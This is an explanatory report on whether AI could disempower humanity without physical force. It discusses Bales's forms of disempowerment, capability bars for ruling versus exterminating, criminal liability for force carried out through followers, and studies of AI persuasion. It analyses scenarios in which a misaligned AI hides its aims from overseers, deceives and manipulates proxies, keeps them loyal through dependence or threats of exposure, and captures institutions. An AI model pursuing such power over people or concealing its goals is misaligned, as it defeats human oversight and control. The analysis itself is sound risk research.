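# Whether AI could disempower humanity by persuasion, economic leverage and institutional capture, without physical force

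## What does it mean to disempower humanity without physical force?

Human disempowerment, in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), means humanity's lasting loss of influence over the decisions that shape its future. People could stay alive, healthy and even rich while it happened. Lenders, employers, preachers and newspaper owners have often gained power over people without violence. The question is whether an AI system with goals of its own could gain such power over everyone, permanently.

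The worry starts with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system could arise by accident, because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback and cannot fully predict how they will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

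The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales sets out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) why people fear harm from more capable AI systems. Some of these systems will probably choose their actions to promote a goal. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so a system with a bad goal may seek all three. If it succeeds, the result is a takeover, in which AI systems actively gain decisive power over human affairs against human interests. Experts disagree sharply about whether this could happen. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI. Bales notes that LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton take it seriously.

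Takeover is an act, while disempowerment is a condition, and either can occur without everyone dying. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. They write that humans might remain numerous and prosperous but lose any real say over where civilisation goes. They count this loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A government that hands a decision to a machine for ten years and then takes it back has not permanently lost it in this sense.

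Some researchers also use "disempowered" for something much smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, counts a person as "situationally disempowered" when, for instance, their actions stop matching their own values. This can happen to one user in a single chat and last less than a day. It matters here only because it might contribute to the disempowerment of humanity.

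### Power over people and power to act

Bales's main contribution is to distinguish two meanings of "power." Power-over is the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales cares most about the capacity to build a flourishing life.

The difference between power-to and power-over matters because a common argument confuses them. It holds that AI systems will become powerful, that one party's power is another's weakness, and that humans will therefore become weak. But the reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that power helps with most goals. That is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, which need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. Only power-over has to involve another party, and even that party may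 not mind. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. So an AI system could grow rich without people losing anything. To show that people would lose, one has to show either that the system will gain power-over them, or that the way it gets or uses its power-to will take something from them.

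Bales then distinguishes three forms that the loss can take.

Domination is illegitimate power over others. An employer who sponsors a foreign worker's visa, and uses that to make her clean his house unpaid on Sundays, dominates her. What makes power illegitimate is contested. Bales mostly stays out of the dispute, but he presents two views that would judge a wealthy AI system differently. On the stricter view, power over people is domination unless the holder exercises it for their benefit. On the looser view, it isn't domination if they in fact benefit, whatever the holder's motive. An AI system that paid its human staff well, purely because it needed their work, would dominate them on the stricter view and might not on the looser one. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the mere ability to interfere is domination, so the worker is unfree even in weeks when her employer asks for nothing.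 Bales sets that version aside and asks about control that AI systems actually exercise.

Incapacitation is the loss of power-to, meaning that people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or make a decent daily life. This can happen without anyone giving them orders. If a factory poisons the river above a fishing village, the villagers lose their living even though the owner has never told them to do anything.

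Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation. On a small scale, a distant authority might run a village well, with reliable bin collection and a good school, but give villagers no vote on where the motorway goes. Of Bales's forms, this one is closest to disempowerment as defined above and the most compatible with comfort. He describes an extreme case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks it is.

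Which of these an AI system would bring about depends a good deal on its goals. Bales contrasts a trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute with a system whose goal is to make money without limit. The first has little use for control of civilisation, but the second might have a use for everything. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop unlimited goals, and he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. He concludes that radical disempowerment would follow fairly readily if AI systems were far more capable than people and had vast goals, but that the existing arguments for those premises are speculative.

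One case fits Bales's scheme badly. Suppose people keep every vote and every office, but an AI system has shaped what they want, so that they freely choose what suits it. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he says it raises similar issues. It seems better to count it as disempowerment if the shaping lasts, because people who can only choose what something else has taught them to choose have little influence left.

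### Three means that need no violence

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a political party or a school teacher can be in control without physical machinery. Engineers tend to think of control more narrowly, as physical intervention, like the rods in a reactor. Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, sorted the ways of influencing a person into direct physical power over the body, rewards and punishments, and influence on opinion, and only the first requires physical force.

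In this report, persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do through communication, including deception and manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. They talk it over with an AI assistant and, without noticing, come under pressure to rank economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. If they then sign a petition they would have refused to sign a week earlier, their behavior has changed without anyone paying or threatening them. Repetition may matter more than any single argument. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains real influence as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. If that is right, a pre-release test that finds no single answer dangerous can miss most of the danger, because the user's trust keeps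 changing after the test.

Economic leverage is influence gained by owning, lending, paying, or withholding what others depend on. Suppose a local newspaper gets half its advertising income from one company. The company's manager mentions that he is reviewing the advertising budget, and the editor drops a story about the company's accounts. This differs from persuasion because the editor's opinion of the story has not changed. Bales grants that AI systems might use "economic levers and social manipulation" to exert power without force, but adds that the argument for disempowerment is harder to make if peaceful trade serves an AI system better than violence.

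Institutional capture is gaining control of an organisation's decisions while its outward form and legal authority stay in place. For example, the trustees of a pension fund might all rely on the same AI adviser to set the agenda, write the briefing papers and recommend how to vote. After a few years, they might approve every recommendation. Members would still elect the trustees, and the trustees would still sign the minutes, but the adviser would decide where the money goes. The clerk who transfers it would do so because the signatures are in order, without anyone having persuaded or bribed her. The textbook chapter *Dimensions of power* lists this reason for complying under authority, as when a young child obeys its parents because they are in charge.

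Russell remarked that we can classify power by how it influences individuals or by the type of organisation involved. Persuasion and economic leverage fit the first classification, but capture fits the second, which makes it awkward to group with them. Whoever captures an organisation can use the means it already has, such as a pension fund's money, a broadcaster's audience or an interior ministry's police.

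### Where physical force begins

Physical force here means violence, bodily restraint, or the credible threat of either, whoever carries it out. Soldiers who shoot because an AI system persuaded them to are therefore using physical force, though whether that force counts as the system's own is a separate question.

The political scientist Robert Dahl ranked the means of influence from most to least acceptable. According to Wikipedia's *Robert A. Dahl*, manipulative persuasion ranks above inducement, followed by "power" (the threat of severe punishment), coercion (power with no way out) and, last, physical force. Dahl puts the threat of jail at the same level as the threat of losing a job. The table adapts his scale to separate the two, because jail is physical restraint and dismissal is not.

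| Step | Everyday case | Physical force? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | A doctor explains why a patient should stop smoking | No |
| Manipulation | A salesman lies about a rival's product | No |
| Inducement | A firm offers a bonus for weekend work | No |
| Threat of loss | A manager threatens to sack anyone who refuses | No |
| Ordinary coercion of police and courts | A court sends bailiffs to evict a tenant | Yes, though few would call it violence |
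| Open violence | Soldiers fire on a crowd | Yes |

Whether an AI system has used physical force can depend on whether ordinary law enforcement counts as force. Suppose a system, through companies it controls, lawfully buys most of the housing in a city. The tenants pay their rent and follow the house rules, and no one uses violence against them. But a tenant who stops paying will get a court order, then a visit from bailiffs and, if he resists, from the police. If ordinary law enforcement counts as force, the system has ruled the city by force since the first lease, with the state's officers supplying it, whereas under a definition limited to open violence it has used none.

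Whether AI could disempower humanity without physical force depends on what counts as physical force. If it includes the police enforcement behind property, contracts and statutes, the answer is no, almost by definition. This reading is too broad, since it implies that every pension fund uses force. If only open violence counts, the answer depends on facts about AI systems and societies. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether a takeover would need any force beyond what the society already uses every day to uphold its own laws.

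### A plan, or a drift

In a takeover, AI systems act to gain power. People could also lose control without any system trying to take it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first case active loss of control and the second passive, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "loss of control" for both.

Disempowerment can be passive, with people handing decisions to AI. A bank might let an AI system decide on loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and hospitals, tax offices and then ministries might do the same. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that each such decision could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. People could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. This is usually called gradual disempowerment, and it does not require a misaligned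 system. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without AI gaining any. They also stress that control comes in levels, so losing it over something minor does not mean losing it over what matters most.

Which evidence is relevant depends on whether a system plans a takeover or humanity loses power through drift. A system that plans a takeover has to hide its aims, keep to its plan for a long time and overcome people who resist once they notice. A drift needs no secrecy, but nothing is working to protect it, so people who notice in time may be able to reverse it. A misaligned system might also decide that its best plan is to let a drift continue and discourage people from stopping it.

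### The two claims

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives a popular version of the claim that persuasion, economic leverage and institutional capture could be enough to disempower humanity. It argues that Hitler and Putin both first gained power through democratic processes and then gradually removed checks on it, and that nothing is stopping AI from doing something similar. The comparison offers limited support for the claim, because both men commanded police and soldiers once they were in office. Their careers show that one can reach power without conquest, but are much weaker evidence that one can keep it without force.

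The other claim is that the same means could never kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people live scattered across the planet, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. Evidence that an AI system could run a government is therefore not evidence that it could cause human extinction. A single credible way to kill everyone without violence would refute the claim, and the likeliest candidate is deprivation. Bales notes that an AI system with unlimited aims might take the resources people live on without ever giving them an order. But hungry people would usually try to take food that was being kept from them, and stopping them would require force.

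## Why might ruling humanity take less physical capability than exterminating it?

The capability bar for an outcome is the minimum set of abilities an AI system would need to bring it about. The bars for killing all humans and for ruling them may differ, perhaps most in physical capability, meaning control of machines, weapons, laboratories and other means of acting directly on the world.

1. Extermination is a physical event. Something has to happen to every human body, so a physical process has to reach every person.
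2. Disempowerment is a relation between people and whoever directs them. It exists once enough people, in the right positions, act as directed, and it lasts as long as they go on doing so.
3. Words and money can change what people do.
4. An AI system with almost no physical capability could therefore disempower humanity, but it could not exterminate humanity.

An AI system trying to exterminate humanity could persuade people to do some of the killing, but those people would have to die too.

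The second step does not specify how many people must comply or for how long. It also needs a further condition, since people lose control of their future only if the directions cover the decisions that shape it and they have no realistic way to stop following them. Bales's basketball coach directs his players without disempowering them, because they agreed to it and can presumably leave the team.

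Almost nobody would deny the third step on a small scale. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems persuaded people better than human experts did, though their advantage was much smaller months later. Money also gets people to act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, gives the example of an AI agent that can pay people for services because it has credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform. But the conclusion needs a much stronger version of this step, in which words and money change what the most powerful people do, the change lasts, and rivals are arguing and paying for the opposite. An advertiser who can sell more of a product cannot necessarily get a defence minister to give up control of an army. The argument depends mostly on this stronger version, which has the least evidence.

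### The arithmetic of killing everyone

There are about 8 billion people. A disaster that killed 99.9% of them would leave 8 million alive, roughly the population of New York City. One that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000, and even that might not mean extinction, since a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 4,000, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995% of humanity.

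The last survivors would be the hardest to kill, because they would be on remote islands, in hiding, or somewhere that happened to be safe. A community that cuts itself off tends to survive or die together, so extermination depends on reaching the most isolated group. A method that kills nearly everyone in cities could fail completely there.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study he led on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of society that left survivors.

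The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI system somehow launched every warhead in the world, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They judged disease a plausible extinction threat, but an AI system would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. They found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, though deliberate and far more extreme warming could. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. *Extinction of the human species*, a broader scholarly review, similarly states that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

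The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to those three threats. That is a fair criticism, since showing that three routes are hard does not show that every route is. But by any route, including ones nobody has thought of, killing all but a tiny fraction of humanity would still leave many survivors.

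### What ruling leaves out

Vermeer's team also identified four things an AI system would need to kill everyone, and concluded that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. Comparing them with what a system would need to rule by persuasion, economic leverage and institutional capture shows where the difference in physical capability comes from.

| Requirement in the RAND study | Extermination | Disempowerment without force |
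|---|---|---|
| An objective | The death of everyone | Control, or any goal that control would serve |
| Control of key physical systems | Needed | Not needed if the people who run them comply |
| Persuading people to help, and hiding its actions | Needed until nobody can stop the killing | Needed until nobody can take control back |
| Carrying on without human support | Needed | Not needed, since people keep working |

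A ruler can do without the second and fourth requirements, which are the physical ones. A government does not need its own robots to run a power station if the station's staff turn up for work. The third requirement remains and may well be harder to meet, because a ruler has to keep people cooperating for much longer.

### How many posts would be enough?

A ruler also does not have to reach everyone. Nobody has a reliable count of the people an AI system would need to control, but a rough estimate is possible. The world has about 195 states. If the system had to control 100 ministers, senior judges, military and police commanders, central bankers and heads of major companies in each, the total would be about 20,000 people. At 1,000 per state, it would be about 200,000, or one person in 40,000.

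Either figure could be badly wrong. A few states hold most of the world's military and economic power, and if the others followed them, a thousand posts might be enough. But a minister's order does nothing unless clerks, engineers and police officers carry it out. If an AI system had to win over willing officials at every level, it might need ten million people or more. Software may also replace people in some posts. If a bank lets software decide its loans, whoever controls the software controls the lending without having to persuade any loan officers.

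Even ten million people is only about one in 800 of the world's population, but the fraction is a poor guide to difficulty. Heads of government have bodyguards, advisers, rivals and newspapers watching them, and gaining a lasting hold over one of them may be harder than selling something to a million ordinary customers.

The Existential Risk Observatory uses the Netherlands in 1940 to show how few people a conqueror has to kill. The country surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. That figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing. More importantly, the Dutch gave in to an invading army that could bomb another city. The case shows that ruling people takes far less killing than exterminating them, but not that it takes no force.

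The German occupation also ended after five years, which matters because disempowerment has to last. Extermination has to reach every person but only has to succeed once, whereas control has to be maintained year after year. If a ruler had a 1% chance of losing power each year, its chance of still ruling would be about 37% after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 9,500. The yearly risk might fall as an AI system learned more and people came to depend on it. But few human governments have lasted even a few centuries, so a risk that low would be hard to achieve.

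### Control first, killing later

An AI capable of ruling humanity may also be able to exterminate it eventually. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that once an AI system controls humanity, it can bring about extinction by any means and over any period. It would not need the physical capability at the start, because it could have people build the factories and weapons, for whatever reason it gave them.

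One reader objected that this moves the goalposts, because losing control to an AI system does not make a nuclear arsenal any better at killing everyone. Extermination would still require reaching people on the most remote islands, but an AI that already ruled would have more time and resources to prepare, and fewer opponents. So the higher bar for extermination gives little protection to people who have already lost control. Whether they would then die depends largely on the system's goals. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a takeover by misaligned AI to kill a large share of humanity but thinks literal extinction unlikely, though he calls the topic very speculative.

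### Two routes in the 2026 failure-mode analysis

Sienicki and Sienicki, who distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, published their failure-mode analysis in October 2026. Engineers use failure-mode analysis to list the ways a machine could break and to score how likely and serious each one is. Sienicki and Sienicki leave out the scores. They break each imagined disaster into steps and ask what could cause or prevent each step. They do not describe how to cause harm or estimate the probability of extinction.

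They describe two broad routes to a permanent loss. In the first, an AI system causes harm that spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors of the resulting catastrophe cannot recover. The second is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back. This route needs no catastrophe, so it does not depend on a physical process that reaches people all over the world.

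They express this as a sum. Let p be the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss if the catastrophe happens. Then

total risk = p × (1 − Q) + the probability of a permanent loss without any catastrophe.

As a hypothetical example, if p were 2% and Q were 95%, the first term would be 0.1%. Working only on surviving catastrophes could bring that term almost to zero without changing the second. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops the second term must give a reason.

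They also answer the objection that AI has no body by pointing out that a system can act through software, organisations and people. But they hold that intelligence alone is not enough, because what a system can do also depends on its resources, on the decisions people let it make, and on whether it can coordinate with others. Each step needs its own evidence. Officials' current reliance on AI advice supports the first step of the second route, but it is little evidence that they could never stop relying on it. The second route takes little physical capability, which supports the argument for two bars, but nobody has evidence for its last step, which limits that argument.

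### Less physical capability is not the same as easier

The main objection is that the argument shows only that non-physical means could be enough in principle. An AI system that relied on them would need other abilities to make up for its lack of physical capability, and it might need those at just as high a level.

Ruling humanity would take foresight. A system that wanted to control a finance ministry for decades would have to anticipate elections, court cases, newspaper investigations and the ambitions of junior officials, and adjust its plans each time it guessed wrong. It would also need secrecy, at least if people would resist once they knew. If 1,000 people knew what the system was doing, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure would be about 63% within a year and over 99% within five. The system could lower the risk by keeping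 its helpers ignorant of whom they served, but then it would have to maintain a separate false story for each of them. It would need coordination too. Many copies of the system could work at once, but as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, they might coordinate unreliably and might all share the same weakness.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this objection some support. It found that the AI systems of early 2026 could not cause a loss of control. The abilities they lacked were mostly non-physical, such as planning over long periods and hiding their actions. But developers are improving long-term planning because customers want it.

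Ruling humanity may take less physical capability than exterminating it, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier. Extermination also needs foresight, secrecy and coordination, as the third requirement in the RAND study implies, but it may need less of them. It needs them only until the killing can no longer be stopped, while ruling needs them for as long as anyone might take back control. An AI able to exterminate humanity might therefore still be unable to rule it.

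Bales argues that an AI system would want power over people mainly to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. A system that is too weak cannot gain that power, while one that is strong enough has little to gain from human work and little to fear from human anger. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. If it doesn't exist, any system able to rule people would have little reason to do so, although it might still take the resources they live on.

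## Does force used by human followers count as the AI's own?

An AI system that ruled through people could leave any violence to them. Its guards might beat a trespasser, or a president who relied on its advice might send soldiers to break a strike. Whether the system had ruled without physical force depends on whose force one counts, and there are three plausible rules for deciding that.

- The machines-only rule counts force only when the AI system applies it through devices it controls, such as drones or robots.
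- The procurement rule also counts any violence, or credible threat of violence, that the system gets people to carry out by paying, persuading or deceiving them.
- The enforcement rule also counts the police and courts that uphold laws and contracts the system has shaped, even if nobody resists them.

A dictator may never strike anyone, but sign orders that lead police officers he has never met to make arrests. A human version of the machines-only rule would count only his own hands and any weapon he fires, so he would be using no force. That result is absurd, and the other two rules avoid it.

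Hired guards are a less obvious case. Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse company and pays a security firm to keep people out. If the guards carry batons and would use them, they pose a credible threat, which counts as the system's force under the procurement rule. If they only check badges and phone the police, the arrangement involves force only under the enforcement rule.

Suppose an AI system helps a politician win a fair election, and he takes command of the army and orders troops to clear a square. Under the procurement rule, the violence counts as the system's if he gave the order because the system fed him false reports of a plot, but only as his if he would have given it anyway. Under the enforcement rule, why he gave the order hardly matters, because the police were already enforcing laws the system had drafted for him.

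| Case | Machines-only rule | Procurement rule | Enforcement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator who never strikes anyone | No force | Force | Force |
| An AI system that hires guards | No force | Force, if the guards use or threaten violence | Force |
| An AI system whose proxy commands an army | No force | Force, if the system brought the violence about | Force |

### How criminal law treats the person behind the killer

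Courts have had to decide how to treat leaders who kill through others. In many legal systems, someone who uses an innocent person as a tool, for example by tricking a nurse into giving a poisoned injection, commits the crime personally. That idea fits badly when the killers know what they are doing. The German lawyer Claus Roxin developed a theory for such cases, having in mind Nazi officials like Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps from a desk.

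Roxin argued that a leader commits a crime through an organisation if it has a tight hierarchy, if it works at least partly outside the law, and if its members are interchangeable, so that when one refuses to kill, another will do it. The second condition matters because subordinates in a law-abiding body can always obey the law instead. If all three conditions hold, the leader can be as sure of the result as if he were using a tool. He needs no control over any particular killer, and each killer is also fully responsible.

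The leading case is Alberto Fujimori, president of Peru in the 1990s. A secret unit within the armed forces, the Colina group, murdered civilians it suspected of supporting the Shining Path guerrillas. The German criminal lawyer Kai Ambos records in *The Fujimori Judgment* (2011) that Peru's Supreme Court convicted Fujimori in 2009 as an "indirect perpetrator" of crimes committed in 1991 and 1992, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judges also required that the killers be favourably disposed to the crime. Peruvian courts had developed that condition in the trial of the Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán. His followers were harder to replace than a state's soldiers, but they were reliable because they shared an ideology.

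This addition matters for AI because an AI system might have devoted followers long before it had anything like an army. But devotion without organisation may not be enough. The judges who tried the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga in The Hague found that his militia had no effective central chain of command, so he could not have controlled the killings in Roxin's sense.

Leaders can also be responsible in weaker ways. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Duterte* (2026) lists several that prosecutors allege against the former president of the Philippines over killings of suspected criminals. Indirect co-perpetration requires a common plan, control over the people who carry it out, and a contribution without which the crime would not have happened or would have happened very differently. Ordering requires a position of authority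 and an instruction, which need not be in writing. Inducing requires only influence that directly affects the crime. Aiding and abetting covers practical help and moral encouragement, even if they did not change the outcome. ABC News' *Ex-Philippines strongman Rodrigo Duterte pleads not guilty to crimes against humanity* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty when his trial opened on 30 November, and cites a Human Rights Watch official who says his forces ran a reward system for killings.

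The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, so it could not try an AI system. But a system that paid for killings, or persuaded people to commit them, would be doing something close to inducing a crime, which does not require holding office. A system that only drew up the plan might still have made an essential contribution, since the court accepts contributions made at the planning stage. Criminal law therefore comes close to the procurement rule, except that it grades a leader's responsibility by their degree of control and influence.

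### Threats and the power behind them

An AI system might also get people to use lawful force, such as an eviction. Criminal law is little help in such cases, but the philosophy of coercion is useful. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation.

The philosopher Robert Nozick started the modern debate about coercion in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he held roughly that one person coerces another by credibly threatening to make some action worse for her, provided that she refrains from it partly for that reason. A gang that threatens to burn down a shop if it opens coerces the owner if she keeps it closed partly because of the threat. On this view, the gang does not coerce her if she opens anyway or if its members tie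 her up, because they have not influenced her choice.

Nozick also distinguished a threat from an offer by asking whether the proposal leaves someone worse off than in the normal course of events. He saw that "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. If a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating in return for some task, the proposal is an offer by the first standard but a threat by the second. Nozick preferred the standard that the slave would choose, which makes it a threat. The philosopher David Zimmerman later described an employer who offers starving islanders a pittance while stopping them from building boats. He thought the offer coercive because the employer was keeping them from something better. By that reasoning, an AI system that made a town dependent on it, blocked other employers and then offered jobs would also be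 making a coercive offer, though it had threatened nobody.

Scott Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, rejects Nozick's starting point. He thinks coercion is mainly a use of power, in which a stronger party limits what a weaker one can do. On this view, handcuffs and prisons are the clearest cases of coercion, whereas Nozick's account excludes them. A law against murder is also coercive, even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway.

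Anderson adds that once police protect property, an owner can control people by refusing them access to it. He suggests that exclusion from banking and credit is a newer power of this kind, and that it is greater when a few institutions hold it jointly. An AI system that controlled most payment companies could stop a journalist from paying her rent without going near her, and bailiffs would then evict her.

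Anderson's argument gives the enforcement rule its best support, and also a way to limit it. Anderson is most concerned about an agent that builds up a general power to stop others from acting and then uses it against them. By that standard, a pension fund that collects rent differs from an AI system that buys most of a city's housing to control the tenants, even if both rely on the same bailiffs.

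### What the AI needs and what people suffer

The right counting rule depends on the question. The machines-only rule suits the capability bar, which covers the abilities an AI system itself needs. A system that can hire guards needs money and a plausible employer, but it does not need robots. Describing the outcome requires at least the procurement rule, because people are just as confined when their guards are human. An AI system could disempower humanity with no physical capability of its own and still cause a civil war on the way. Calling that a takeover "without physical force" would be accurate about the system's own capabilities but would leave out the violence it caused.

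Even if the ban on physical force doesn't cover violence by human followers, an AI system would still have to find people willing to use violence, pay or convince them, and keep them on its side. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. The system may not need many people, since *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. But an AI system that held no official position would need a human proxy to command those battalions.

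### A portfolio of ambitious people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, responds to a friend's view that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice new tricks and push back, so nobody gets far ahead for long. The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each took over a country, so a superintelligent AI system could help someone do the same. It would back several people at once and give more help to whoever made progress. The author expects that faster routes to power exist and offers this one as a minimum.

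One objection is that even dictators work within limits that other people set. The author replies that they still had enough power to order vast construction and weapons programmes, which is all an AI system would need if it planned to do without people later. Another objection is that the three men were lucky to live in times of crisis. The author replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI system could also wait, or help to bring about a crisis, as much Leninist writing advises. Some users have already upset their own lives to serve a chatbot, which suggests that an AI system could find recruits.

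Backing many politicians does make luck matter less. If an AI system backs 100 politicians, each with an independent 1% chance of reaching the top, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real chances would not be independent, since a scandal about AI money could ruin many of the candidates at once. Rival politicians would probably have AI help as well.

The historical examples show that one person can take over a country, but not that a hidden backer can choose that person and keep control of him. People who act on another's behalf have interests of their own, and the other party can't fully observe or correct what they do. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The conservative politicians who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 expected to control him, but he soon pushed them aside. The German government let Lenin cross its territory in 1917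 because it hoped he would take Russia out of the war. He did, but his government then supported revolutionaries in Germany. Backers of ambitious locals, such as the East India Company in India, have faced the same problem.

The essay notes that the people in its examples had an unusually explicit desire for power, and such people are the least likely to keep taking instructions after they win. Roxin's idea of interchangeable followers helps to explain why. Before anyone has won, the 100 politicians are interchangeable, and the AI system can drop one who disobeys. Afterwards only the winner has the army, so he is no longer interchangeable with the other 99. If he had a 10% chance of breaking away each year, he would have about a 35% chance of staying loyal for ten years. In a single country, the chance that the portfolio produced at least one leader who reached the top and stayed loyal that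 long would then be about 29%.

The system might keep control of its proxy by making him depend on its advice, by threatening to expose him, or by hiding from him that it had aims of its own. A proxy who doesn't know he is serving the system has no reason to betray it, but no particular reason to follow advice he dislikes. The essay's only remark on the problem is that AI surveillance should make it easier for future dictators to control their subordinates. If the system ran the surveillance, it could also watch the dictator, and might learn of his plan to break with it early enough to warn his rivals.

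Forethought describes a more thorough solution. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people, and if the systems were secretly misaligned, they might later take power from the leader they had put in place. Replacing clerks and tax inspectors would take only software, but replacing soldiers would take robots, and then the AI system would be using force even under the machines-only rule. An AI system that has to rule without machines of its own is therefore the most exposed to disloyal proxies.

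### Could people help to exterminate humanity?

If an AI system can count as capable of ruling when people supply the force, the same standard has to apply to extermination. A system with no machines of its own might get people to carry out mass killing, just as it might get them to guard a palace. The claim that persuasion, economic leverage and institutional capture could never kill everyone would then be false, unless people would serve a new ruler but not help cause their own extinction.

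That reply has considerable merit. A ruler can offer wages, office and safety, but no reward is of use to someone who will die along with everyone they might have left it to. A proxy who discovered the plan would also have a very strong reason to break away and warn others. And Roxin's interchangeable killers would run out, because each stage of an extermination would leave fewer people to replace those who refused, and nobody would remain to kill the last killers.

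But the reply assumes that helpers know what they are helping with. Many people might each do a task that looked ordinary, or believe that only an enemy would die. A reader's comment under the essay on persuasion suggests that an AI system would convince everyone that AI was safe, have people build robots able to run civilisation, and only then take over, without anyone having agreed to die. A few people might also help knowingly. One person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, though most of them would have no useful skill or access.

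So "never" is too strong. People's unwillingness to die makes extermination by proxy much harder, but does not rule it out. Extermination would still require physical means that ruling does not. A ruler can use existing police and armies, which already reach most of the population. No existing organisation can reach and kill every person on Earth, so an AI system would first have to get people to build the means to do so without realising their purpose.

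## How well do AI systems persuade people, and how far does that reach?

An AI system with no machines of its own can act only through people, so it has to be able to persuade them. Early AI systems were no better at this than humans. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' belief fell by 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. The experiment did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, but Linch (2026), a researcher who writes for Forethought, points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had worked far less well.

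Researchers at the University of Zurich later tested GPT-4o on people who did not know they were in a study. Its accounts posted on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds, and they were more persuasive than about 98% of human users. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash. Linch thinks the lying made the test more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power would lie too. But the forum's members had asked for arguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people.

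### The contest with expert persuaders

Neither study included skilled people trying hard to win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* included such people. Researchers from Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published it in June 2026. Its four preregistered experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

The first three experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics. A persuader's effect is the shift in average agreement, in points, compared with the control group.

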